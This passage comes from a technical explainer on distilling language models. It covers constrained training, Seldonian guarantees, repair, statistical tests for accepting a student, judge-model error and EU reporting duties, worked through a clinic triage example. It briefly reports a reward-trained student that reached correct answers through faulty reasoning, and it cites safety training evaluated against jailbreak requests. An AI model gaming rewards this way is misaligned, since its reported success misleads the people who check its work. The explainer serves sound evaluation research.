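where $p$ is the true probability, $g$ is the old classifier's and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Distillation with the old classifier as teacher has the same solution when the label term has weight $\lambda$. If a message has a 70% chance of being urgent and the teacher gives it 30%, then $\lambda = 0.5$ leads to 50%. Putting more weight on the teacher term is thus equivalent to setting a tighter limit on divergence. The proof assumes a classifier that can represent any probabilities, so it holds only approximately for a real student.

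This limit is convenient because it needs no labels. But it applies to the average divergence over all messages, so a student can satisfy it and still differ greatly from its teacher on the urgent 2%. It also pulls the student towards the teacher's errors. The clinic would still need its limits on misses and false flags.

In *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025) rewarded a student language model for correct answers to mathematics problems only while its total divergence from the teacher stayed within a limit. Beyond that limit, the student received a penalty that grew with its divergence.

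They compared this method with training on either aim alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained only on the reward got 75% to 80% of final answers right, but when a judge model compared its reasoning with that of the other students, it preferred the reward-trained student's in only 12% to 19% of comparisons and the other student's in 39% to 55%. One reward-trained student reached 4.76 through faulty working, then rounded it to the correct answer, 5. Students trained only to match the teacher got fewer answers right. The combined method produced better reasoning than the reward alone and got a competitive share of answers right.

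Zimmer and colleagues argue that a budget is much simpler to choose than a penalty weight, although they still ran preliminary experiments to choose their budget. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) instead used a fixed penalty for disagreement. They were building simple models to explain game-playing agents, so fidelity was their goal.

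### Training on the student's own mistakes

On-policy distillation trains the student to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. It also takes little compute, because the teacher gives feedback on every token, while a reward for a correct answer is one number for the whole attempt. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of Qwen3 reported that it gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time.

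A developer might therefore want to concentrate training on the problems the student gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and, in their main experiments, Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They trained the student on 904 competition problems that it solved at most 75% of the time. The student's accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as its divergence from the teacher kept shrinking.

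Their explanation is that the teacher's probabilities depend on the text so far. Once the student has written a wrong step, the teacher predicts how a text containing that step would continue. The student may then learn to continue from the mistake more as the teacher would, without learning to avoid it.

The evidence for a general decline is weaker than a drop in all eight configurations suggests. Two configurations didn't use on-policy distillation. One learned from correct answers without a teacher, and the other imitated reference solutions. The main test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% on it in three attempts. Three training runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points.

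The same training code raised a weaker student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 easier problems, so a programming error is an unlikely cause of the decline. But that test changed both the student and the difficulty of the problems, so it doesn't establish that concentrating on failures was the cause. Until someone tests this directly, a developer should mix problems the student can solve with those it can't, and measure accuracy on new problems throughout training, because the falling divergence wouldn't have revealed the decline here.

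On-policy training also gives a student little practice in behaviours it never tries. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes training on the teacher's answers first, which would give a student that never mentions ambulances some examples to start from. It also found that a teacher must have capabilities that are new to the student, which a larger model from the same family may not have. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, from Apple, found no single setup that worked best for every task and student size.

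The teacher can be a copy of the student with the requirement written into its prompt. The student answers without the requirement in its own prompt, and training moves its probabilities towards the copy's. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) used this method to make reasoning models safer without making them worse at reasoning. The method balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers did. The gains were largest on small models, at 8.85 points for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B.

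*PolicyAlign* (2026) does the same with a written safety policy. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it reduced the success rate of attacks to zero for all three models tested. It also refused fewer harmless requests that look dangerous than other training methods did. The method is attractive to a clinic that has already written down its requirements. It can teach only what the model already does with the policy in its prompt, so the clinic should test that first. If the model still misses chest pain with the requirement in its prompt, its copy will be a poor teacher.

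A teacher that sees more than the student can also make the student overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes this problem for teachers with extra information, such as the solution to a problem. Its remedy is to take the student's target confidence from its own results:

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x,a_k)$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the student's answer $a_k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. A student that solves a problem in three of eight attempts should learn to report a confidence of 37.5%, even if the teacher is nearly certain. This requires a way to check answers, and the clinic can check urgency but not the tone of a reply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that tested whether a distilled agent's confidence in finishing a task is accurate when the agent works from its own earlier actions.

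### Searching for a better design

Accuracy, size and robustness can also depend on the student's architecture. MORPH, Panichella's method for distilling models of code, searches possible designs and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning that no other design it found is better on one aim without being worse on another.

Compared with AVATAR's students, MORPH's were 47% more robust to renaming and needed 25% less computation. They were about the same size and at least as accurate, with gains of up to 6%. The search gives the developer several students to choose from instead of one, so stakeholders can decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

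The main risk is that the search favours students that pass one particular test. For example, MORPH's students withstood ordinary synonyms, but some did much worse against the misleading names in Awal and colleagues' attacks. A developer should therefore test the chosen student with changes that the search never used. The search must also train and test many candidates, which is practical for students of 3 megabytes but probably not for a language model with billions of parameters.

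### Returning no model

None of these methods ensures that the student will meet its requirements on new data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that can decline to return a model. They called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, $g$, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure, $\delta$. The algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

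$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The algorithm first splits the data in two. It uses one part to train a candidate that it predicts will pass a test on the other part. The test calculates an upper bound on the candidate's rate of undesirable behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

For the clinic, $g$ is the miss rate minus 10%, and $\delta$ might be 5%. Suppose the second part of the data has 200 urgent messages. If a student misses 12 of them, its miss rate is 6% and the upper bound is 8.8%, so it passes. If it misses 16, its miss rate is 8%, but the upper bound is 11.2%, which is over the 10% limit, so the clinic gets no student. Some clinics would find this frustrating, but they would have too little evidence to rely on the second student.

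Thomas and colleagues tested the idea by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, a standard algorithm often chose treatments that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a treatment in 200 trials, and could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

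The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad model, not the share of returned models that are bad, so if all of a developer's students are bad, every one that passes will be bad. Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. If each bad student has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who trains 14 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one through. The clinic should therefore record every attempt and use new test messages after each failure. As Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't prevent behaviour that the user never thought to measure.

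Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to be helpful while limiting harm. One learned model scored how helpful each answer was, and another, the cost model, scored how harmful it was. They used a Lagrangian like the clinic's, but added a margin to the harm score so that candidates would be more likely to pass the final test.

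In 30 trials with the smallest model and a tolerated failure probability of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits on harm with a larger model. Their algorithm met all five, while an earlier method without a final test failed to meet the two strictest. They ran each comparison only once.

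The guarantee covers the average harm score, so many harmless answers can offset a few dangerous ones. A limit of zero doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm, because the cost model learned only from comparisons of which answer was more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would fit those comparisons equally well. The guarantee also assumes that users' requests continue to resemble those in the test.

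These models learned from human preferences, not from a teacher. The final test uses only a model's outputs, so a developer could apply it unchanged to a distilled student. The clinic could avoid the problems with the harm score by counting missed messages that nurses have labelled.

### Repairing a finished student

A clinic that has downloaded a student may have no access to the data that trained it. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, propose a repair for this situation. It needs pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, and a proxy dataset, which is general text that stands in for the missing training data. The objective has three parts:

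$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \Psi_{\text{proxy}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{student}}\rVert^2$$

The first part, $\Psi_{\text{proxy}}$, penalises changes to the student's outputs on the proxy data, and the last penalises changes to its weights. The middle part teaches the new behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log P(\text{good}) - \alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(\text{good})}{\text{odds}(\text{bad})}\right)$$

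Its first term makes the good answer more likely, and its second increases the good answer's likelihood relative to the bad one's. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In practice, Shubham and colleagues take a single step towards the solution. They estimate how strongly each change to the weights would affect the student's outputs on the proxy data, and prefer changes that have little effect.

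They repaired students of GPT-2 and Qwen, using one test of truthfulness and one of everyday ethical judgement:

| Students | Size | Ethics, improvement in log-odds | Truthfulness, improvement in log-odds | Worst rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 120 to 760 million parameters | 5.3% to 8.6% | 1.6% to 4.8% | 1.56% |
| Qwen | 200 million to 1.2 billion | 5.3% to 8.5% | 4.0% to 6.1% | 0.35% |

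Every student improved on both tests with either of two proxy datasets. According to the paper's abstract, perplexity rose by less than 1%, but the increase exceeded 1% in three of the GPT-2 results.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the scores are log-odds, so the same proportional change in odds gives a different percentage depending on the starting score. For the largest GPT-2 student, the ethics score improved from −3.51 to −3.81 and the truthfulness score from 6.29 to 5.99, where lower is better. The paper reports these as gains of 8.55% and 4.77%, although both are changes of 0.30. If the logarithms are natural ones, each change cuts the odds by about a quarter. The researchers didn't test whether the repaired students write more truthful answers.

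They also report no scores for the teachers, which may have been no more truthful than the students. The results therefore show that the method can change a student, but not that it restores truthfulness lost in distillation. They don't compare the method with ordinary training on the same pairs of answers, which would be simpler. The largest student has 1.2 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of Mistral's largest Ministral 3 student.

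The repair is still worth trying when retraining is impossible, since it takes one step and needs little data. The most likely failure is that the student gets worse in a way perplexity doesn't show, because perplexity is an average. So after a repair, the clinic should repeat all its behavioural tests, including those the student passed before.

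## Deciding whether to accept a student and reporting what it lost

Once the developer has trained or repaired a student, the clinic has to decide whether to use it. The clinic should first write down its requirements and how much failure it will tolerate, and set aside test messages that nobody uses for training. It can then run both the teacher and the student on those messages and compare the results with those limits.

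Even a rule written in advance can be ambiguous. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) fixed the rules before auditing claims that quantized models were as good as their originals, but one rule turned out to have two readings. The number of claims that seemed to rest on too small a test went from 1 to 5, then to 4, and back to 1 when Singh decided that the second reading was wrong. A clinic can catch such ambiguities by applying its rules to made-up results before the real test.

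### Testing whether the student is worse

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares two models on the same items. It uses only the items where one model is right and the other wrong. With $b$ drops and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two models are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a drop, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the clinic's current student, the results are:

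| Messages | Drops | Gains | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Urgent | 65 | 5 | 51.4 |
| Other | 235 | 295 | 6.8 |

The test finds no difference overall, but the student is clearly worse on urgent messages and better on the others.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version that checks only whether the new model is worse. It treats each flip as a coin toss. The chance of getting at least 65 heads in 70 tosses is about 1 in 90 trillion, so luck can't explain the student's result on urgent messages.

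They tested mostly quantized models, on up to 25,282 questions. The test detected a loss of 0.8 points in a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which a rule that ignored changes under 2 points would have missed. Counting flips alone would not have been a reliable substitute for the test, because that copy flipped 9.0% of its answers while another flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy. One model that was both pruned and distilled lost 2.6 points and flipped 21% of its answers, though the comparison can't separate the effects of pruning and distillation.

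Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several tests: pooling all the flips, taking the worst single result, or combining the probabilities from the separate tests. Pooling the clinic's urgent messages with the others would hide the problem again, while the other two methods would reveal it.

Some answers flip even without compression. When the researchers ran the same model twice, or changed only the hardware or software that ran it, tiny rounding differences flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers. The clinic should therefore run its teacher twice and count the flips before attributing all of the student's flips to distillation.

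McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) used five versions of each of 100 tasks, and warns that the test treats these related results as independent. To compensate, the paper also reports how many whole tasks improved or got worse. The clinic has the same problem if it tests five spellings of one message about chest pain.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

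Suppose the developer retrains the student, and a new test on 200 urgent messages gives 12 drops and 8 gains. McNemar's statistic is 0.8, so the difference is not significant. But the student's miss rate was 2 percentage points higher than the teacher's, and the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is 5.7 points. The test was too small to rule out a serious loss. A smaller test would have been even less likely to detect one, so a developer who treats "not significant" as "equivalent" benefits from testing less.

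A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring evidence that the student's loss is acceptably small. The clinic first chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept, and then accepts the student only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin. With a margin of 3 points, this student fails because the data are compatible with a loss of 5.7 points. The clinic can collect more messages or keep the teacher.

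Stakeholders can choose the margin by considering its consequences. If 200 of every 10,000 messages are urgent, 3 points means six more missed emergencies. The number of messages needed is about

$$n = p_{\text{flip}} \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2$$

where $m$ is the margin and $p_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of items that flip. This gives a student that is truly as good as its teacher an 80% chance of passing. With 10% flips and a margin of 3 points, the clinic needs 687 urgent messages, which it would have to find among about 34,000 ordinary ones. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers.

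The formula comes from Singh, who uses it to test equivalence, which requires the new model to be neither worse nor better by more than the margin. For this stricter test, the number of items the formula gives provides only about a 60% chance of passing. An 80% chance requires about 39% more items.

The number of questions needed depends on the share of answers that flip, not directly on how hard the questions are. Quantized copies typically flipped 14% of answers on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, so by Singh's calculation a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA. A student that flipped 21% of answers, like Kübler and colleagues' pruned and distilled model, would need about 3,200.

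Losses within the margin can also add up. If the clinic replaces its student every year and compares each new one only with the previous one, five successive students could each lose 3 points, for a total loss of 15. The clinic should keep comparing new students with the original teacher.

### Limits on serious failures

For some behaviours, the clinic has an absolute limit, such as that the student may miss at most 1% of messages about chest pain. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ such messages would be $0.99^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so 299 messages without a miss show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the clinic decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 473 messages.

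The clinic set this limit separately for English and Spanish, so it needs 299 messages in each language. It receives 500 messages about chest pain a year, so collecting both sets would take more than a year, and probably much longer for the less common language. Rewording messages doesn't solve the problem. If the clinic made five versions of each of 60 messages, and the student always got all five right or all five wrong, 300 passes would show only that the miss rate is below 4.9%.

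A student that barely meets the limit will usually fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of handling 299 messages without a miss, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The developer should therefore aim well below the limit, or the clinic should pay for a larger test that allows a few misses.

### Testing many requirements

If the clinic checks 20 independent requirements for signs that the student is worse, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

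$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

Holm's method, which *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* applies to its 18 tests, keeps this chance at 5% or less. It uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real difference. The clinic sorts its 20 p-values, compares the smallest with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

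This protection makes real losses harder to find. If urgent messages in Spanish had 8 drops and 1 gain, the p-value would be 2%, but Holm's method would require 0.25% or less if this was the smallest of the 20 p-values. A clinic should still treat such a result as a warning and test more Spanish messages.

When the student must be shown to meet every requirement, the clinic doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because a student that breaks one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing that requirement's test, however many others there are. But a good student with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all. The clinic should therefore let only the few most important requirements block a student, and test those thoroughly.

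### When the grader makes mistakes

Nurses can't read thousands of drafted replies, so the clinic might have another language model grade them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 8% of safe ones. If 5% of the student's replies are unsafe, the grader will flag

$$0.90 \times 5\% + 0.08 \times 95\% = 12.1\%$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction for this kind of error. Here, that means subtracting 8 percentage points from the share of flagged replies and dividing the result by 0.82, the difference between the two rates.

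The clinic can only estimate those rates, by having nurses label a sample of replies. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, include this uncertainty in the test. If the clinic's limit is $\ell$, and the grader catches a share $s$ of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, the limit on flagged replies becomes $\ell' = f + (s-f)\,\ell$. The student passes if the share the grader flags is below

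$$\ell' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\ell'(1-\ell')}{n} + \frac{\ell^2 s(1-s)}{n_{\text{unsafe}}} + \frac{(1-\ell)^2 f(1-f)}{n_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of replies the grader checks, and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $n_{\text{safe}}$ are the numbers of replies the nurses label unsafe and safe. With 10,000 graded replies, 100 labelled unsafe and 300 labelled safe, a student can pass the 5% limit only if the grader flags fewer than 9.6% of its replies, which corresponds to a true rate of about 1.9%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 safe replies, so labelling more of these would help far more than grading another 10,000. Feng and colleagues also show that if the grader is poor enough, the clinic would do better to use the nurses' labels alone.

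Comparing two models is harder, because the grader may treat them differently. For example, it might pass 95% of correct replies from either model, but 20% of the teacher's wrong replies and 50% of the student's, perhaps because the student's mistakes sound more plausible. If the teacher is right 80% of the time and the student 75%, the grader will then pass 80% of the teacher's replies and 84% of the student's.

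Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this with real models. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 at judging Qwen's answers but only 0.09 at judging Gemma's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting both models' results with the same estimate of the grader's errors could then favour the wrong model with apparent confidence. The clinic should therefore have nurses check the grader separately on the teacher's replies and on the student's.

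Simple grading programs can fail too. One model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text. This is another reason to test a student's formatting separately.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

Showing that a student recommends a fatal dose in no more than one reply out of 100,000 would take about 300,000 replies without a failure. Researchers have developed several methods that need fewer replies, and these methods make different assumptions.

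Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails by sampling from an altered version that fails more often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes work that creates the altered version by changing the original model's internal activity. The method then weights each failure by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. For example, an altered student might recommend a fatal dose in 10 of 1,000 replies. If the original student is a thousand times less likely to write each of those 10 replies, its estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000.

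In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. Their method starts many replies and periodically shifts effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure. It identifies these from the model's internal activity, so it suits a student whose weights the clinic has but not a vendor's closed teacher.

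*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates how likely each of many test requests is to produce the failure, and extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the much larger number received after release. The extrapolation assumes that future requests will resemble past ones. Developers can also search deliberately for requests that cause the failure, but they may find some that no patient would send, or miss the ones that patients do.

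All these methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already thought of. To guard against the fatal dose, the clinic might do better to hold any reply that mentions a dose until a nurse has read it.

### Checking after release

A student that passed in the spring may fail in the winter if patients start writing about a new illness. The clinic plans to read a random sample of unflagged messages, which is useful for finding new kinds of failure but slow. If the student misses 10% of urgent messages, about one unflagged message in 500 is urgent, so a nurse who reads 100 a week will find one about every five weeks. The clinic can look for misses more efficiently among messages that the student scored just below the threshold and in the records of patients who later needed emergency care.

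It can also keep running the teacher on some messages and count how often the models disagree, which needs no labels. The current student disagrees with its teacher on 6% of messages, or about 30 in a weekly sample of 500. More than 46 disagreements would be very unlikely without a real change. An alarm set at the 5% significance level would go off by chance two or three times a year, and staff might learn to ignore it. A rise in disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and a new kind of message that both models get wrong in the same way won't raise it.

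The clinic should repeat its main tests whenever the student, its instructions or the software that runs it changes.

### The Distillation Loss Statement

After the decision, the clinic needs a record that others can check. Wang proposes a short Distillation Loss Statement with eight items. For the clinic's current student, it might look like this:

| Item | What the developer reports | The clinic's student |
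|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | What the student is for and how people will use it | Flags urgent messages from patients, in English and Spanish, for nurses to read |
| Primary metric | The score behind the claim of success | Accuracy: 95% for both teacher and student on 10,000 messages |
| Critical off-metric capabilities | What else matters for this use | Catching urgent messages; asking for detail when a message is vague |
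| Preservation targets | Which teacher outputs the training used to keep those capabilities | The teacher's probability that a message is urgent; nothing for vague messages |
| Stress distributions | The difficult cases used for testing | 200 urgent messages and 100 vague ones |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Where the student differs from the teacher, and what nobody tested | Misses 40% of urgent messages (teacher: 10%); asks for detail on 30 vague messages (teacher: 80); not tested on messages about infants |
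| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Which differences are tolerable or deliberate, and why | Can no longer write computer programs, which the clinic doesn't need |
| Deployment implication | What users should conclude | Do not use this student to flag urgent messages; retrain it and test again on new messages |

The fourth and fifth items are easy to confuse, but preservation targets belong to training and stress distributions belong to testing. Comparing them can explain a failure. Here the developer did not train the student on vague messages, so its poor result on them is unsurprising. The sixth item is probably the most useful to a buyer, because it requires the developer to list the gaps in the tests.

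Like any comparison with the teacher, the template can miss faults that the teacher and student share. It also has no fields for sample sizes or margins, which Singh's reporting standard for compressed models would add. Developers should state a margin, run a paired test against it, report flips beside the change in score, say how many items they used and how many they needed, and release the result for every item. The clinic can't publish patients' messages, but it could publish whether each model got each message right.

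The statement resembles a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use, performance and limits. But a model card usually covers only one model, so it could show correctly that the student catches 60% of urgent messages but omit that the teacher catches 90%. The simplest solution is to add the statement, which describes what changed between the two models, to the student's card.

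### Objections and current practice

The most obvious objection is the amount of work involved. Wang replies that reporting should be proportionate to the risk, so a simple tool with stable inputs may need only a few sentences. This is a good answer for a shop that tags photographs, but the clinic would need to find 687 urgent messages, which could take nurses months. Writing the statement takes only an hour. If the clinic doesn't have the resources for the tests, it should still write the statement, because it is useful to know what wasn't measured.

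Developers can't see inside a closed teacher, but Wang points out that they can still sample its answers and observe its refusals and tool use. That covers most of what the clinic's patients would notice, though some comparisons, such as exact differences in probability, may be impossible. The clinic should also save the teacher's answers to its test messages, since a vendor can change or withdraw a model.

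Inconsistency is the harder problem. Wang sets no universal thresholds, because a loss that is harmless in one use can be dangerous in another. But a developer who chooses both the critical capabilities and the tests can choose ones the student passes, and two statements may not be comparable. A buyer can avoid much of this by writing the first and third items and asking the developer to complete the rest.

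Wang proposed the statement in 2026, and developers don't have to use it. Singh's audit suggests how much practice would have to change. None of the 16 claims about quantized models came with a numerical margin set in advance or item-by-item results for the tests it relied on, and five gave too little information to assess. Several of the claims came from official model cards, so publishing a card doesn't ensure that readers can check a claim. But by Singh's formula, the tests behind ten of the eleven claims that could be assessed had enough questions for a margin of 2 points, so better reporting would have taken those developers little extra work.

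### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some reporting for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist also includes a system that alerts people when performance drops.

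The article sets no minimum score, names no metric, and does not require a comparison with a teacher. A provider of the clinic's student might declare only its 95% accuracy, although a regulator could reasonably argue that the share of urgent messages missed is also a relevant metric.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A clinic that later replaces a teacher with a student would need legal advice on whether this counts as a significant change.

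Technical standards could make "appropriate" more precise. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, when the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), was last updated, and that standard covers quality management.
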